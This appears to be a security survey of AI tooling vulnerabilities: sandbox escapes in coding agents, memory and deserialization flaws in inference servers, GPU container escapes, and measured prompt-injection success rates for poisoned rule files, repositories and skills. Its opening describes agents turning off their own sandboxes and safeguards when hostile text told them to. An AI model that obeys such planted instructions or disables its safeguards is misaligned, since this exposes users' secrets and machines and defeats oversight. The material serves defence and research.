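OX Security tested the escape with a control, which few of the other reports describe doing. Its researchers started two sessions with the same settings and told both to write a file outside the project. Only the session that had called the interface succeeded, so the sandbox had been working until the agent turned it off. DeepSeek released a fix on 27 August, three days after OX Security submitted its report, and the researchers confirmed that it worked.

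As with Copilot a year earlier, the agent could change the settings meant to restrain it. The problem persisted into the autumn. Smith (2026), in *AI Coding Assistants’ Built-In Browsers Open a Path to Developer Secrets*, reported flaws in the browsers built into Cursor, Copilot, Codex, Visual Studio Code and Claude Desktop. Malicious web pages could exploit these flaws to steal credentials, read local files and get agents to disable their own safeguards.

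The Codex flaw that OpenAI declined to treat as a vulnerability in April 2026 was in the sandbox. Zero Day Initiative's *(0Day) OpenAI Codex Sandbox Escape Vulnerability* (2026, ZDI-26-305) attributes it to poor isolation in the part of Codex that runs JavaScript. If a user had Codex process a repository containing malicious JavaScript, the code could escape the sandbox and run with the user's privileges. ZDI doesn't specify whether the model had to follow planted instructions or only had to run the project's code. ZDI published the flaw on 28 April without reporting a fix.

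### Disputes over severity

Only Cursor fixed the Docker flaw, which it rated as high severity, though Pillar's overview marks the flaw simply as fixed. OpenAI and Google responded differently to almost the same report and also disputed some of the other findings.

| Flaw | Conditions, besides hostile text or code | Vendor's response |
|---|---|---|
| Codex, Docker | Network access on; according to OpenAI, also explicit permission to connect to Docker | OpenAI called the behaviour unintended and paid a reward, but classed the report as informational and declined a CVE |
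| Gemini CLI, Docker | Network access on | Google's team said its documentation already explained the risk |
| Antigravity, permissive sandbox | Secure Mode off; commands run without approval | Google accepted the report as valid but downgraded it as difficult to exploit |
| Antigravity, task file | The user reopens the project | Google gave the same response |
| Codex, JavaScript | A feature outside what OpenAI calls the default product surface | OpenAI rejected the report as out of scope |

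Google's argument is strongest for the permissive sandbox. Secure Mode is on by default, so the flaw affects only users who turn it off and also let commands run without approval. Lisichkin answers that people choose automatic approval when they get tired of prompts, and that they turn on the sandbox because they expect it to protect them. That is a good reason to fix the flaw, but it is still less serious than one that affects everybody.

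The downgrade is harder to defend for the task file attack because it worked in Secure Mode. Google said the attacker would have to trick the user or get them to trust a repository with planted instructions. Pillar replied that developers take this risk every day, according to The Next Web's *Researchers escaped four top AI coding agents’ sandboxes without ever breaking them*. Google had fixed the search tool flaw, which an attacker could exploit through the same kind of repository. The only extra requirement for the task file attack was that the user reopen the project, which most developers do routinely.

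OpenAI's position on Docker is more reasonable, if its description of the current permissions is accurate. A user who explicitly lets the agent connect to Docker has given it a powerful tool, but may think they have only allowed it to run containers, not to read everything in their home folder. A clear warning when the user grants access would help more than a paragraph in the documentation.

OpenAI and Google were partly arguing about how many people use the risky settings, but neither Pillar nor ZDI published an estimate, and the vendors' replies didn't include one. The vendors are in the best position to find out. Without such figures, it is reasonable for them to fix the default configuration first, but much less reasonable to decline a CVE, because users who have changed the defaults most need to hear about the flaw.

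## Inference servers, databases and model files

Attacks on coding agents usually need a developer to open a project or give the agent a task. The software that runs models is often easier to reach, because it takes requests from many users and loads files published by strangers. An attacker can misuse a function the server offers over the network, exploit a memory error in its code, or supply a file that runs a program when loaded. The best-documented cases come from the 2025 Berlin contest, because vendors have since fixed those flaws, while many details of the 2026 entries are still secret.

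### How a leaked name exposed Triton

NVIDIA's Triton server can run models built with several frameworks. It hands each request to a component called a backend, and one of the most popular is the Python backend. Wiz's *Breaking NVIDIA Triton* describes a chain of flaws that could let a stranger take over the server.

The Python backend has one part that receives requests and another that runs the model's code. They exchange data through shared memory, a region of memory that more than one program can use. Programs find a region by its name, and the backend gave its private region a long random name.

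The attack started with a very large request, which caused an error. Triton's error message to the sender included the full name of the private region. This was a minor leak by itself. GCVE (2025) files it under CWE-209, the category for error messages that contain sensitive information.

Triton also has a public feature that lets a client share memory with the server, which saves sending large inputs over the network. The client names a memory region, and Triton reads inputs from it and writes results to it. Triton did not check whether the region belonged to the client. An attacker could therefore supply the leaked name and use ordinary requests to read and overwrite the backend's private memory.

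That memory held pointers, which tell a program where in memory to find something, and messages between the two parts of the backend. An attacker could take control by changing a pointer to make the backend read or write outside the region, or by forging messages. Wiz withheld the final steps, so its account explains how an attacker got into the private memory more clearly than how they would run a program.

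The missing ownership check was a more serious mistake than the error message, because a name can leak in other ways. NVIDIA released fixes in version 25.07 on 4 August 2025.

Wiz had reported the chain on 15 May, the same day that its attempt on Triton failed at the contest. The attempt probably used the same chain, which would mean that it failed even though the flaws it targeted were serious. A day later, a team from Qrious Secure broke Triton with four bugs. *Pwn2Own Berlin 2025* (Childs, 2025) lists this as the first full win against Triton.

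### LM Studio's undisclosed bugs

Much less is public about LM Studio. Childs reports that OtterSec's single bug in 2026 was a code injection, meaning that the program ran the attacker's text as code. The five bugs that STAR Labs chained have not been described publicly. Zero Day Initiative's *Published Advisories* lists no advisories from the contest for LM Studio, Ollama, Chroma or Megatron Bridge between the start of September and 13 November 2026, although the usual 90-day disclosure period ended in August. It lists four for Codex, published on 10 September. One covers the flaw in git's file-monitoring helper, so that flaw also came from the contest.

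Trend Micro was not surprised that both teams succeeded, because LM Studio is built on Electron, a framework for making desktop programs with web technology, and inherits many of its problems. In a badly configured Electron program, a script injected into the page may be able to access the computer's files. This is a plausible route from code injection to a takeover, but neither team has confirmed it. LM Studio normally runs on a personal computer and doesn't accept connections from the internet, so an attacker would usually have to reach it some other way.

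### How FuzzingLabs chose and tested its targets

FuzzingLabs, a Paris security company, has published a much fuller account of its preparations for the 2025 contest. The company specialises in fuzzing, or automatically feeding a program huge numbers of malformed inputs and watching for crashes. Ventuzelo and Benazzouz explain in *Breaking AI Inference Systems* that the team compared the six AI targets before choosing, based on how complex the code was, how much of it outsiders could reach, how easily the team could run it, how well its developers had tested it, and how much damage a bug could do.

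The team started with Ollama and Triton. It already knew Ollama's code, which was easy to run and fuzz locally. Ollama also mixed Go with C, where memory errors are common. Triton was changing quickly, had many backends, and had to interpret complicated settings and untrusted model files. Some of these reasons are about convenience, so a product that is easy to test may get more attention even if it doesn't have more bugs.

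The team found that malformed requests could crash the Triton server. A malicious model file could also reveal the memory addresses of the system's standard functions, which helps an attacker get around the random memory layout that operating systems use as a defence.

The bug that FuzzingLabs took to Berlin was a command injection rather than a memory error. When Triton loaded a model, the Python backend put the model's name into a shell command without checking it for characters that the shell treats specially. An attacker could therefore put an extra command in the name, as BeyondTrust did with branch names in its attack on Codex. Anyone who could ask Triton to load a model over the network could run programs with the server's privileges. NVIDIA already knew about the bug, so the entry was a collision. NVIDIA released a fix in September 2025 and gave the flaw a severity score of 9.8.

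According to Ventuzelo and Benazzouz, NVIDIA assigned four engineers to examine Triton and the Container Toolkit once they became contest targets, and the engineers found more than 20 bugs. Four of the five successful Triton entries that year used bugs NVIDIA already knew about. Announcing the targets may therefore have improved Triton's security more than the entries did. But users remained vulnerable until NVIDIA released the fixes, mainly in August and September.

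Before the contest, FuzzingLabs had found seven flaws in Ollama, several involving registries, the online libraries from which Ollama downloads models. A malicious registry could send a small compressed reply that expanded until the computer ran out of memory. It could also redirect a download to another server, and Ollama would send that server the user's access token. FuzzingLabs reported the token theft in December 2024, but nobody reviewed the report. Later, another company's AI code scanner reproduced the demonstration, and that company's report received the CVE.

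Four weeks before the contest, the team found a more serious flaw by fuzzing Ollama with malformed model files. Ollama's Go code accepted overlong values in a file's description of the model. The C++ code that ran the model relied on the Go code to check these values, and copied one into a fixed-size buffer. The excess overwrote neighbouring memory, which gave the team a way to run its own code. Two weeks before the contest, when the exploit was almost working, Ollama's developers removed the bug in a very large rewrite. Nobody attacked Ollama on stage in 2025, so the contest results don't include this flaw.

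### A 13-year-old memory error in Redis

Languages such as C and C++ let programmers manage memory directly. This makes programs fast, but the programmer has to keep track of which memory is in use. The Redis bug from the 2025 contest, CVE-2025-49844, came from a mistake in this tracking.

Redis is a database that keeps its data in memory so that other programs can fetch it quickly. Clients can send it Lua scripts, which it runs in a sandbox. Lua's garbage collector finds data that is no longer in use and frees its memory.

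Wiz's *RediShell* reports that a specially written Lua script could exploit a use-after-free error that had been in Redis for about 13 years. The script manipulated the garbage collector into releasing data that Lua would use again. Redis may reuse the released memory for something else, such as data the attacker's script has just created, and Lua then treats the attacker's values as its own internal records. If those records include pointers, the attacker can choose what Lua reads or changes next. Wiz used the error to escape the sandbox and run programs on the host.

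Official descriptions differ on whether the attacker must log in. Redis's advisory, which Openwall (2025) reproduces, says the attacker must be authenticated. Zero Day Initiative's *(Pwn2Own) Redis Lua Use-After-Free Remote Code Execution Vulnerability* (2025) says no authentication is necessary. Operators can set a password, but the official Redis container does not require one by default, so each description is right for some installations. Wiz's severity score of 10 is reasonable for a server without a password but too high for one that only trusted programs can log in to.

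Redis released a fix on 3 October 2025, 140 days after the contest. Operators who could not update could instead stop users from running Lua scripts. The flaw also affected Valkey, a separate project based on Redis's code, as well as Redis services run by Amazon, Google and Microsoft.

This was the first Redis flaw to be rated critical, according to Wiz. ZDI had put Redis in its AI category because AI applications use it to store and search text. The bug had nothing to do with that use, but the category gave researchers a new reason to examine an old database.

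### Model files with false measurements

GGUF is a file format from llama.cpp, an open-source program written in C and C++ that runs language models on ordinary computers. Ollama and LM Studio can both run models stored in this format. A GGUF file records the size of each of the model's tensors, which are large grids of numbers, and its position in the file. A program that loads the file uses these values to decide how much memory to set aside and how much to read.

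According to SecurityWeek's *Critical Bug Could Expose 300,000 Ollama Deployments to Information Theft*, an attacker could give Ollama a file that declared a tensor larger than the file itself. Ollama then read past the end of the file's data into whatever was next in memory, which could include other users' prompts and API keys. Cyera's *Bleeding Llama* (2026) explains that the attack required only three requests and no login. Ollama fixed the flaw in version 0.17.1, according to the CVE description quoted in The Hacker News' *Ollama Vulnerability* (2026).

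The name recalls Heartbleed, a flaw found in 2014 in the encryption software OpenSSL. OpenSSL also leaked memory because it accepted a false length from the sender.

The flaws in llama.cpp mostly involve integer overflow. Computers store many numbers in a fixed amount of space, and a result that is too large wraps round to a smaller one. Suppose a program's numbers go up to 65,535 and then restart at zero. If a file declares a grid of 300 by 300, the true size is 90,000, but the program calculates 24,464. It sets aside that much memory, then copies in far more data and overwrites the memory that follows. The limit in llama.cpp is much higher, but whoever writes the file can choose dimensions large enough to exceed it.

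Researchers have found this mistake in llama.cpp repeatedly. Cisco Talos' *CVE-2024-21825* describes a 2024 case, and NVD's *CVE-2025-53630 Detail* describes another in the function that opens GGUF files. The developers' fix for the second missed some of the code, and INCIBE's *CVE-2026-27940* (2026) records a way around it. Red Hat's *CVE-2026-33298* describes another in the function that calculates a tensor's size. On 13 November 2026, Zero Day Initiative listed three more flaws in reading GGUF files, including two integer overflows. One of the overflows was in the code for models that handle more than text.

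The developers seem to have fixed individual calculations as people reported them. It would be safer to pass every size from a file through one function that rejects the file if it detects an overflow.

ZDI scored the three November flaws between 7.0 and 7.8, partly because someone has to open the malicious file. That condition protects people who run models only from a few known publishers, but it does much less for a server that lets strangers upload models, which is why the Ollama leak scored 9.1 as a network attack.

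The two bugs that the Out of Bounds team used against Ollama in 2026 are still undisclosed. Trend Micro says the bugs gave access to the host and that one was already known but unpatched. The same team also hacked the Chroma database, for which ZDI's results list only an integer overflow and a race condition. In a race condition, the outcome depends on which of two operations finishes first, and an attacker tries to make them finish in the wrong order.

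The Chroma bugs may not have been memory errors, because Chroma is written in Python and Rust, which prevent most such errors. A calculation in Rust can still overflow, however, and produce a wrong limit. Trend Micro considered Chroma generally well hardened, but contestants hacked it in both 2025 and 2026.

### Files that run code when someone loads them

Some model files can be dangerous to load even if the software loading them has no bug. Python programmers often use pickle to save an object, such as a partly trained model, and load it later. A pickle file contains instructions for rebuilding the object. Python can rebuild some objects only by calling a function, so the instructions can name a function and tell Python to call it with values from the file. An attacker can name a function that runs operating system commands.

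Python calls the function while loading the file, so inspecting the result afterwards is too late. Some newer formats, such as Safetensors, avoid the problem by storing the model's numbers and a description of them, but no instructions to run.

Pickle remains common in research software. On 11 November 2026, the Zero Day Initiative published 47 advisories for Meta software, all marked as zero-days. Nine were for FAIRChem, a chemistry toolkit, and six were for Detectron2, which finds objects in images. All 15 involved unsafe deserialization. The other 32 were for fairseq, a toolkit for tasks such as translation and speech recognition, and its successor, fairseq2.

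Only five of the fairseq advisories concerned deserialization. The other 27 were code injections, and 21 of those involved YAML, a text format often used for settings. In these cases fairseq ran text from a settings file as code. A user who had checked that the model's weights were in a safe format could still be attacked through the settings file that came with them.

The total probably makes fairseq look worse than it is. The 21 YAML advisories cover different models and training components, which suggests that programmers repeated one habit in many places. A single change to how fairseq reads settings might fix most of these flaws.

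Still, earlier reports don't seem to have received much attention. The *facebookresearch / fairseq* page on huntr, a site that pays for bug reports, lists a pickle flaw submitted in June 2025 as pending and a code injection report from 2024 as merely informative.

Many researchers use these toolkits to load models downloaded from strangers. A maintainer could reasonably reply that users should load only files they trust, but this argument is much less convincing for those researchers than for a laboratory that trains its own models.

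Even one company may treat similar reports differently. Hugging Face, which runs the most popular site for sharing models, fixed unsafe loading in its library of image models, according to Zero Day Initiative's *Hugging Face PyTorch Image Models checkpoint Deserialization of Untrusted Data* (2026). But Zero Day Initiative published a similar flaw in Hugging Face's main library as a zero-day 13 months after first submitting it, according to *(0Day) Hugging Face Transformers Transformer-XL Model Deserialization of Untrusted Data* (2025).

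### Winning without pickle

A contestant could make a malicious pickle file in minutes from Python's public documentation, so ZDI excluded pickle from the Megatron Bridge target. Contestants had to find a mistake in how the program handled other input.

The teams had little difficulty. Trend Micro says they found many exploits, although each team needed only one to win. The path traversal that won there is a type of bug that can let an attacker run code by overwriting a file that the computer later runs. The overly broad allowlist is also a familiar mistake, since an allowlist fails if anything on it can run code for the attacker, as with LiteLLM's approved programs.

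Zero Day Initiative (ZDI) has since published two code injection flaws in Megatron Bridge, one of them in the code that reads YAML files. ZDI doesn't label either flaw as a contest entry. Both flaws have lower case numbers than the Codex bugs from the Berlin contest, so ZDI probably received them before the contest.

Programmers sometimes keep using pickle but try to limit which functions it may call, which is hard to get right. Microsoft's Qlib, a toolkit for financial research, uses a component called RestrictedUnpickler for this, and ZDI listed a deserialization flaw in it on 2 November 2026.

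### One unsafe pattern in several inference servers

Pickle is more dangerous when a program accepts it over a network, because an attack then doesn't need anyone to open a file. A large model often runs on several machines, and the parts of the inference server send each other messages. Many servers do this with ZeroMQ, a messaging library whose Python version has a function that receives and unpickles a message in one step.

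Oligo Security's *ShadowMQ* describes how the company found this function in Meta's Llama Stack in 2024, on a connection that required no authentication, so anyone who could reach it could run code on the server. Oligo then found nearly identical code in NVIDIA's TensorRT-LLM, vLLM, SGLang, Modular's Max Server and Sarathi-Serve, a Microsoft research project.

| Project | Response, according to Oligo |
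|---|---|
| Meta Llama Stack | Replaced pickle with JSON, a format that holds only data |
| Modular Max Server | Replaced pickle with msgpack, which also holds only data |
| vLLM | Made a newer engine without the flaw the default |
| NVIDIA TensorRT-LLM | Added a check that each message comes from a sender with a secret key |
| SGLang | Made incomplete fixes |
| Microsoft Sarathi-Serve | Had not fixed it |

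Replacing pickle is the most reliable of these fixes. NVIDIA's check blocks senders without a valid key, but if TensorRT-LLM still unpickles the messages, an attacker who takes over one machine and obtains its key could attack the others.

Oligo attributes the spread to copying and has strong evidence for part of the list. The vulnerable file in SGLang begins with "Adapted from vLLM", and Oligo says Max Server borrowed from both projects. It gives no comparable evidence that vLLM or NVIDIA copied Meta's code. Programmers who needed to send Python objects between machines could easily have chosen the same convenient function independently, especially as its documentation contained few warnings. Oligo also notes that tools such as ChatGPT tend to repeat common examples, including unsafe ones.

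If the convenient function is to blame as well as copying, other projects looking for the flaw have to check every place where one process receives data from another, not just files descended from vLLM.

Later cases support searching more widely. Zero Day Initiative's *(0Day) Hugging Face smolagents Remote Python Executor Deserialization of Untrusted Data* (2025) reports that strangers could send pickle data to smolagents, a library for building AI agents. In October 2026, almost a year after Oligo published its findings, OffSeq's *LMCache* (2026) listed a critical flaw of the same general type in LMCache, which stores earlier work so that inference servers can reuse it. The flaw was in the messaging between LMCache's processes, and exploiting it required no login.

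### Old bugs in new software

Nearly all of these flaws could exist in software that has nothing to do with models, which suggests they aren't specific to AI.

| Flaw | Older counterpart | What AI contributes |
|---|---|---|
| Triton's shared memory | Websites that show any record whose number a visitor types in | Large inputs, which make shared memory attractive |
| Triton's model names | Web forms that pass text to a shell | Models whose names outsiders can choose |
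| Redis's Lua error | Use-after-free errors in web browsers | Nothing |
| llama.cpp's file reading | Overflows in programs that open images and fonts | A young format that changes quickly |
| fairseq's checkpoints and settings | Office documents with malicious macros | A habit of downloading models from strangers |
| Unpickling network messages | Unsafe deserialization in Java servers | Models too large for one machine |

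Ventuzelo and Benazzouz call this "old bugs, new ecosystems", and the cases mostly fit that description. None of the attacks depends on what a model has learned or how it answers a prompt. But the contests probably make the pattern look stronger than it is, because they favour familiar bugs.

Model files are the strongest candidate for a problem specific to AI because of how people use them. Most developers hesitate before running a stranger's program, but they routinely download strangers' models. Many people think of a model as data, which is true of some formats, but a pickle file can run code when it is loaded. Vendors can fix the overflows in llama.cpp without changing how anyone works, whereas getting rid of pickle means converting old models and persuading researchers to stop publishing new ones in that format.

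## Escapes from GPU containers

Code that a malicious model file runs on an inference server often starts inside a container. The damage it can do then depends on whether the attacker can escape to the host machine. The NVIDIA Container Toolkit, which gives containers access to GPUs, has had several flaws that allowed such escapes.

For all these attacks, the attacker must already be able to run a container image on the machine or run code in a container there. An image is the package of files and settings from which a container starts. Customers of a GPU cloud have this access, but a stranger who can only send requests to a well-built server does not.

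### How a GPU weakens the isolation

The Linux kernel gives each container its own files, processes and network connections, and limits how much memory and processor time the container can use. But all the containers on a host share that kernel, and anyone with root access to the host can read or change what is in any of them.

Unlike a website, a language model needs the host's GPU, so its container needs a set of driver libraries and the device files that programs use to reach the GPU. The libraries have to match the driver in the host's kernel, which the person who built the image can't know in advance, so the Toolkit adds them from the host each time a container starts.

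Its privileged hooks do this while the container is still being built. At that point the container has its own file tree, copied from the image, but the kernel has not yet confined anything to that tree. The hooks look up folders in this untrusted tree, create links and attach files from the host.

### A setting inherited from the image

Nir Ohfeld and Shir Tamari of Wiz used one of these hooks to break out of a container at Berlin in 2025. Childs recorded the attempt as a win with one new bug. Wiz's *NVIDIAScape* explains the flaw, CVE-2025-23266.

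An image can set environment variables for the programs in its container, such as one that chooses a language. The Toolkit's vulnerable hook was of a kind that inherits these variables unless the developers configure it not to. Some other hooks start with a clean environment under the standard that container tools follow.

Linux has an environment variable that makes a program load an extra library of code as it starts, and that code runs with all the program's privileges. An attacker could put a malicious library in an image and set this variable to name it. When someone started a container from the image, the hook ran as root on the host and inherited the variable. The hook's working folder was the container's file tree, so Linux found the library there and loaded it. The attacker's code then had full control of the host, before any program in the container had started.

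The instructions for building the image were three lines long. The attack didn't depend on timing or corrupting memory, so it was probably very reliable. Zero Day Initiative's *(Pwn2Own) NVIDIA Container Toolkit Environment Variable Handling Local Privilege Escalation Vulnerability* (2025) attributes the flaw to the Toolkit not restricting environment variables before it started the hook. A privileged program should normally start with only a short list of variables that its developers chose.

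ZDI says an attacker must first be able to run low-privileged code on the machine. For this flaw, getting someone to start the attacker's image was enough. Wiz says an attacker could trick a developer into trying an image or tamper with a repository from which a company downloads its images. Wiz therefore advises companies to first patch the machines that run public or untrusted images, whether or not they are exposed to the internet.

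Taking over a running container would not usually have been enough to escape. An attacker who broke into a Triton server, for example, would have got in after the hook had finished, and would still have needed a way to start a new container with settings of their choice.

NVIDIA published its bulletin on 15 July 2025, 59 days after the contest, and fixed the flaw in version 1.17.8. The Hacker News (2025) reports that NVIDIA gave the flaw a severity score of 9.0. Operators who couldn't update could turn off the hook, which helps containers use a version of NVIDIA's CUDA programming platform newer than the host's driver supports.

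Before version 1.17.5, the flaw affected only machines that used the Container Device Interface (CDI), a newer way of describing which devices a container should get. From 1.17.5 to 1.17.7, it also affected machines that used the older method. A company using the older method therefore became vulnerable to this flaw if it updated from 1.17.4 to one of these versions.

MITRE's *CVE-2025-23266* includes an assessment dated 18 July 2025 in which CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, recorded no exploitation. Wiz had published a working exploit only one day earlier, so the assessment is very weak evidence of what attackers did later.

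### The 2024 flaw and its incomplete fix

Wiz had already found a way out of the Toolkit's containers in 2024. AVID, a database of AI vulnerabilities, describes that flaw, CVE-2024-0132, as a time-of-check to time-of-use race, in which an attacker changes something after a program checks it but before the program uses it. For example, the Toolkit might check that a path leads to a folder inside the container. If an attacker then replaced the folder with a link to the host's files before the Toolkit attached it, the container could access those files.

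The flaw affected the Toolkit's default configuration, but not machines that used CDI. NVIDIA released version 1.16.2 with what its *Release Notes* call "critical security updates", but this fix was incomplete.

An advisory that Zero Day Initiative published in February 2025 traces the remaining problem to the function that attaches files to the container. The function did not lock what it was working on, so an attacker who could run code in a container could still run code on the host. Positive Technologies' *PT-2025-6424* describes this flaw, CVE-2025-23359, as a bypass of the earlier patch. Operators who had installed only that patch were still vulnerable.

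Adding another check is a poor way to fix a race, because its result can be out of date a moment later. It is safer to use file operations that cannot leave a given folder, whatever links the attacker puts there. The change list *github NVIDIA/nvidia-container-toolkit v1.18.1* shows NVIDIA adopting a Go programming language feature that works this way. This evidently didn't remove every race, because NVIDIA later fixed one that affected versions up to 1.19.0.

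| Flaw | Fixed in version | What went wrong |
|---|---|---|
| CVE-2024-0132 | 1.16.2, incompletely | A race let a container reach the host's files |
| CVE-2024-0134 | 1.17.0 | Links created as a container started could lead outside its files |
| CVE-2025-23359 | 1.17.4 | The first fix left a race in the function that attaches files |
| CVE-2025-23266 | 1.17.8 | A hook on the host inherited the image's environment variables |
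| CVE-2026-24260 | 1.19.1 | Another race, which could let an attacker run code |

At least four of the five flaws arose because privileged setup code relied on something the container could influence. NVIDIA's notices give too little detail about the 2026 race condition to tell whether it had the same cause. The repetition suggests the design is the main problem, since any new setup step gives the Toolkit's developers another chance to make the same mistake.

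### The 2026 entries

Three teams attacked the Toolkit at Berlin in 2026. On the first day, the researcher chompie, from IBM's X-Force, escaped the container with a single bug, but the security company Interrupt Labs could not get its exploit working in time. On the second day, according to Childs, 0xDACA and Noam Trobishi succeeded with a use-after-free, the type of memory error that Wiz had used against Redis.

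A use-after-free would be a different kind of mistake from those in the table. The Toolkit's newer parts are written in Go, which normally prevents such errors, so the bug is more likely to be in libnvidia-container, an older component written in C. However, neither winning team's bug is public.

One fix that could be related is for CVE-2026-24260, which became public on 1 July 2026, about six weeks after the contest. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-24260* (2026) gives it a severity score of 8.5. Red Hat's *CVE-2026-24260* offers no adequate workaround, so operators had to update. AWS's *CVE-2026-24260* (2026) shows that Amazon Linux users waited until 20 July for the fixed package.

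The timing would fit IBM's undisclosed bug, but there is reason to doubt the connection. In 2025, the Zero Day Initiative (ZDI) published its advisory six days after NVIDIA's bulletin. This time, ZDI had listed no advisory for the Toolkit by 13 November, more than four months after the CVE appeared, although it had published advisories for bugs in other products from the same contest.

Other people were also looking for races in the Toolkit. huntr's *nvidia / nvidia-container-toolkit* page lists a report from 22 May 2026 of an escape through a race in a CDI hook, marked as a duplicate of an earlier report. The page also lists several other alleged escapes from the same spring, most involving hooks, links or file paths. These are unconfirmed, and anyone can submit a report, but the researchers were looking in places where NVIDIA had made mistakes before.

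### Several customers on one machine

Suppose a cloud provider owns a machine with eight GPUs and rents two to each of four customers. Each customer supplies a container image. Three customers run models for their own users, and the fourth is an attacker who signed up with a stolen payment card.

In the cheapest arrangement, all four containers run directly on the host and share its kernel, and the provider installs one copy of the Toolkit. The attacker uploads an image that exploits the environment variable flaw, and when the provider's system starts it, the attacker gains root access to the host. They can then copy the other customers' models and training data, read their users' prompts, and take API keys from memory. They can also change the models' replies, including tool calls sent to a coding agent.

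A machine like this usually holds credentials for downloading container images and for reporting to the provider's central system. If the provider gave every machine the same credentials, the attacker might also reach customers on other machines.

Wiz says it had earlier used similar container escapes to reach sensitive customer data at Replicate, which runs models for other companies, and at the cloud provider DigitalOcean. Wiz also calls the Toolkit flaw a "systemic risk" across the AI industry, but that is harder to assess because Wiz doesn't say how many providers let customers share machines without a stronger barrier than containers.

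A more careful provider puts each customer in a separate virtual machine with two GPUs. Each virtual machine has its own kernel and its own copy of the Toolkit. The same image still exploits the flaw, but the attacker becomes root only in a virtual machine that holds no other customer's containers. They can interfere with any monitoring software the provider runs there and use any credentials the provider left inside. To read another customer's files or memory, they would need a second exploit, against the hypervisor, the software that keeps the virtual machines apart.

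| What the attacker wants | Containers directly on the host | One virtual machine per customer |
|---|---|---|
| Other customers' models, prompts and keys | Within reach after the escape | Needs a second exploit, against the hypervisor |
| The provider's credentials on the host | Within reach after the escape | Needs the same second exploit |
| Credentials the provider stored beside the container | Within reach after the escape | Within reach after the escape |

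The provider has to put a separate boundary around each customer. A single virtual machine containing all four containers would protect the provider's host, but not the customers from one another.

Hypervisors have flaws too. Trend Micro reports that at the 2026 Berlin contest, STAR Labs used a memory error to break VMware's ESXi and won an extra prize for running code across the boundary between customers. The bug was in ESXi's virtual network adapter. ZDI paid $200,000 for that entry and $50,000 for IBM's attack on the Toolkit, though prizes are only a rough guide to difficulty. An attacker facing both a container and a hypervisor would need working exploits for both at the same time.

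Wiz recommends separating customers with at least one strong barrier, such as virtualisation, rather than with containers alone. Wiz sells cloud security products, but following this advice doesn't require buying any of them, and the Toolkit's record supports it. However, each virtual machine needs memory for its own operating system and takes longer to start than a container, which a provider that starts thousands of short jobs a day would notice.

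The case is weaker for a company that builds its own images and doesn't share its machines. No other customer can attack it from the same machine, so an attacker would first have to tamper with an image or break into a running container. But few companies build everything themselves, and one that starts from a public image is trusting the image's publisher with the host as well as the container.

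## Controlled experiments on prompt injection

An experimenter can measure how often a model follows planted instructions by running hundreds of attacks and counting the failures as well as the successes. The experimenter can also change one thing at a time, such as the model or the user's request. Contests and case reports rarely show how often attacks work, because they record successful ones.

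Experiments also cover attacks that ZDI's rules exclude, such as getting an agent to reveal a secret without running the attacker's code. But most experiments measure only what the model does, so they miss bugs in the harness. For example, Codex could run a malicious git filter as soon as the user opened a project, and no test of whether the model follows injected instructions would have detected that.

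### Poisoned rule files and repositories

In *Your AI, My Shell*, Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2025) tested Cursor and GitHub Copilot with poisoned rule files. Developers download rule files to tell an editor how to write code for a particular language or framework. The team wrote 314 malicious instructions, based on a public library of commands that companies use to test their defences, and tried them in five software projects. In each test, the user asked the editor to reorganise the code according to the rules. The team counted an attack as successful if the editor ran a command that matched the attacker's aim, even if the command didn't finish.

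When Cursor was set to choose its own model, it ran the attacker's commands in 67% to 84% of tests, depending on the project. On one project, Copilot followed the attacker's instructions 52% of the time with Claude 4 Sonnet and 41% with Gemini 2.5 Pro, while Cursor followed them 69% and 77% of the time with the same models. The attack's success rate therefore depended on the editor as well as the model, which would be very hard to learn from a contest.

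The researchers let both editors run every command without asking for approval, which they argue many developers also do. Their figures measure how often the model complied, so they don't show how often a careful user would come to harm. The attacks also varied widely in severity. Instructions to gather information about the computer, such as listing its environment variables, worked 91% of the time. Instructions to send data out worked 56% of the time, but there were only nine of them.

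Rewording the user's request made little difference, with 15 to 19 of 20 attacks succeeding each time. Rewording the text around the malicious instruction mattered much more. One version failed in all 20 attempts, and another succeeded only once. A success rate therefore depends on the style of attack as much as on the editor.

Zhu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Payload*, used a newer model, GPT-5.4 in Codex, and a stricter test. They hid malicious code in 20 real projects and counted an attack as successful only if a secret file's contents reached a server they controlled. Over 1,920 runs, the attack's success depended heavily on the task they gave the agent.

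| Job | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|
| Run the project's tests | 45.5% |
| Install and build the project | 24.9% |
| Add a feature | 14.8% |
| Fix a bug | 8.6% |

An agent told to run the tests usually runs them, while an agent fixing a bug has to choose which code to read and change, so it is less likely to run the poisoned file. Running tests was also the riskiest task with GPT-5.5 in Codex, GPT-5.4 in OpenCode, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in Claude Code.

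Unlike the rule files, this malicious code didn't need the model to follow injected instructions. The agent leaked the secret less often than a careless developer would have, since running the same tests by hand without reading them would have leaked it every time.

Adding security rules to the prompt made the agent warn the user more often but did not clearly reduce the number of successful attacks. The warning often came after the code had run.

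Success rates also need a baseline, because a model may produce the result an attacker wants even without an attack. *LongPIBench* (2026) includes a code-review test on eight models. With no attack, the models produced the attacker's preferred result 9% to 27% of the time. A simple planted instruction raised the rate to as much as 75% for one model but left another's unchanged at 27%. Text presented as coming from someone in authority succeeded at least 86% of the time with every model.

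### Skills and MCP tools

A skill is a folder of instructions, sometimes with scripts, that teaches an agent a job such as editing presentations. Many defences against prompt injection try to stop a model from following instructions in the material it reads. These defences don't help much with skills, because the agent is supposed to follow a skill's instructions.

*Skill-Inject* (Schmotz, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues, 2026) tested Codex, Claude Code and Gemini CLI with instructions planted in 23 skills, using 202 combinations of instruction and task. Some of the instructions were plainly harmful, such as encrypting the user's files and deleting the originals. On single attempts, the models in the main comparison carried out these harmful instructions between 8.5% (Claude Haiku 4.5) and 68.3% (GPT-5.1-Codex-Mini) of the time.

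Other instructions could be legitimate, such as backing up each document to an outside server. Models followed these 41% to 79% of the time, which is hard to call a failure because a company might well want the backups. The researchers therefore also tested the models with a policy that forbade the action. Across three models, the policy reduced the average rate from 47% to 26%, but the remaining cases are more worrying because the models broke an explicit rule.

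Attacks worked better when the harmful steps were in a script that came with the skill, often because the model ran the script without reading it. Zhu and colleagues found much the same with test files. Agents seem more likely to catch harmful instructions they read than harmful code they only run.

Companies can scan skills before installing them. *SkillSecurer* (2026), which reviews research on the subject, reports that scanners looking for known patterns caught only 21% to 35% of prompt injections and similar attacks, while detectors based on language models caught up to 98%. Schmotz and colleagues found that the language models they used for screening approved most clean skills and caught most poisoned ones, but many of the models also rejected actions that the policy specifically allowed.

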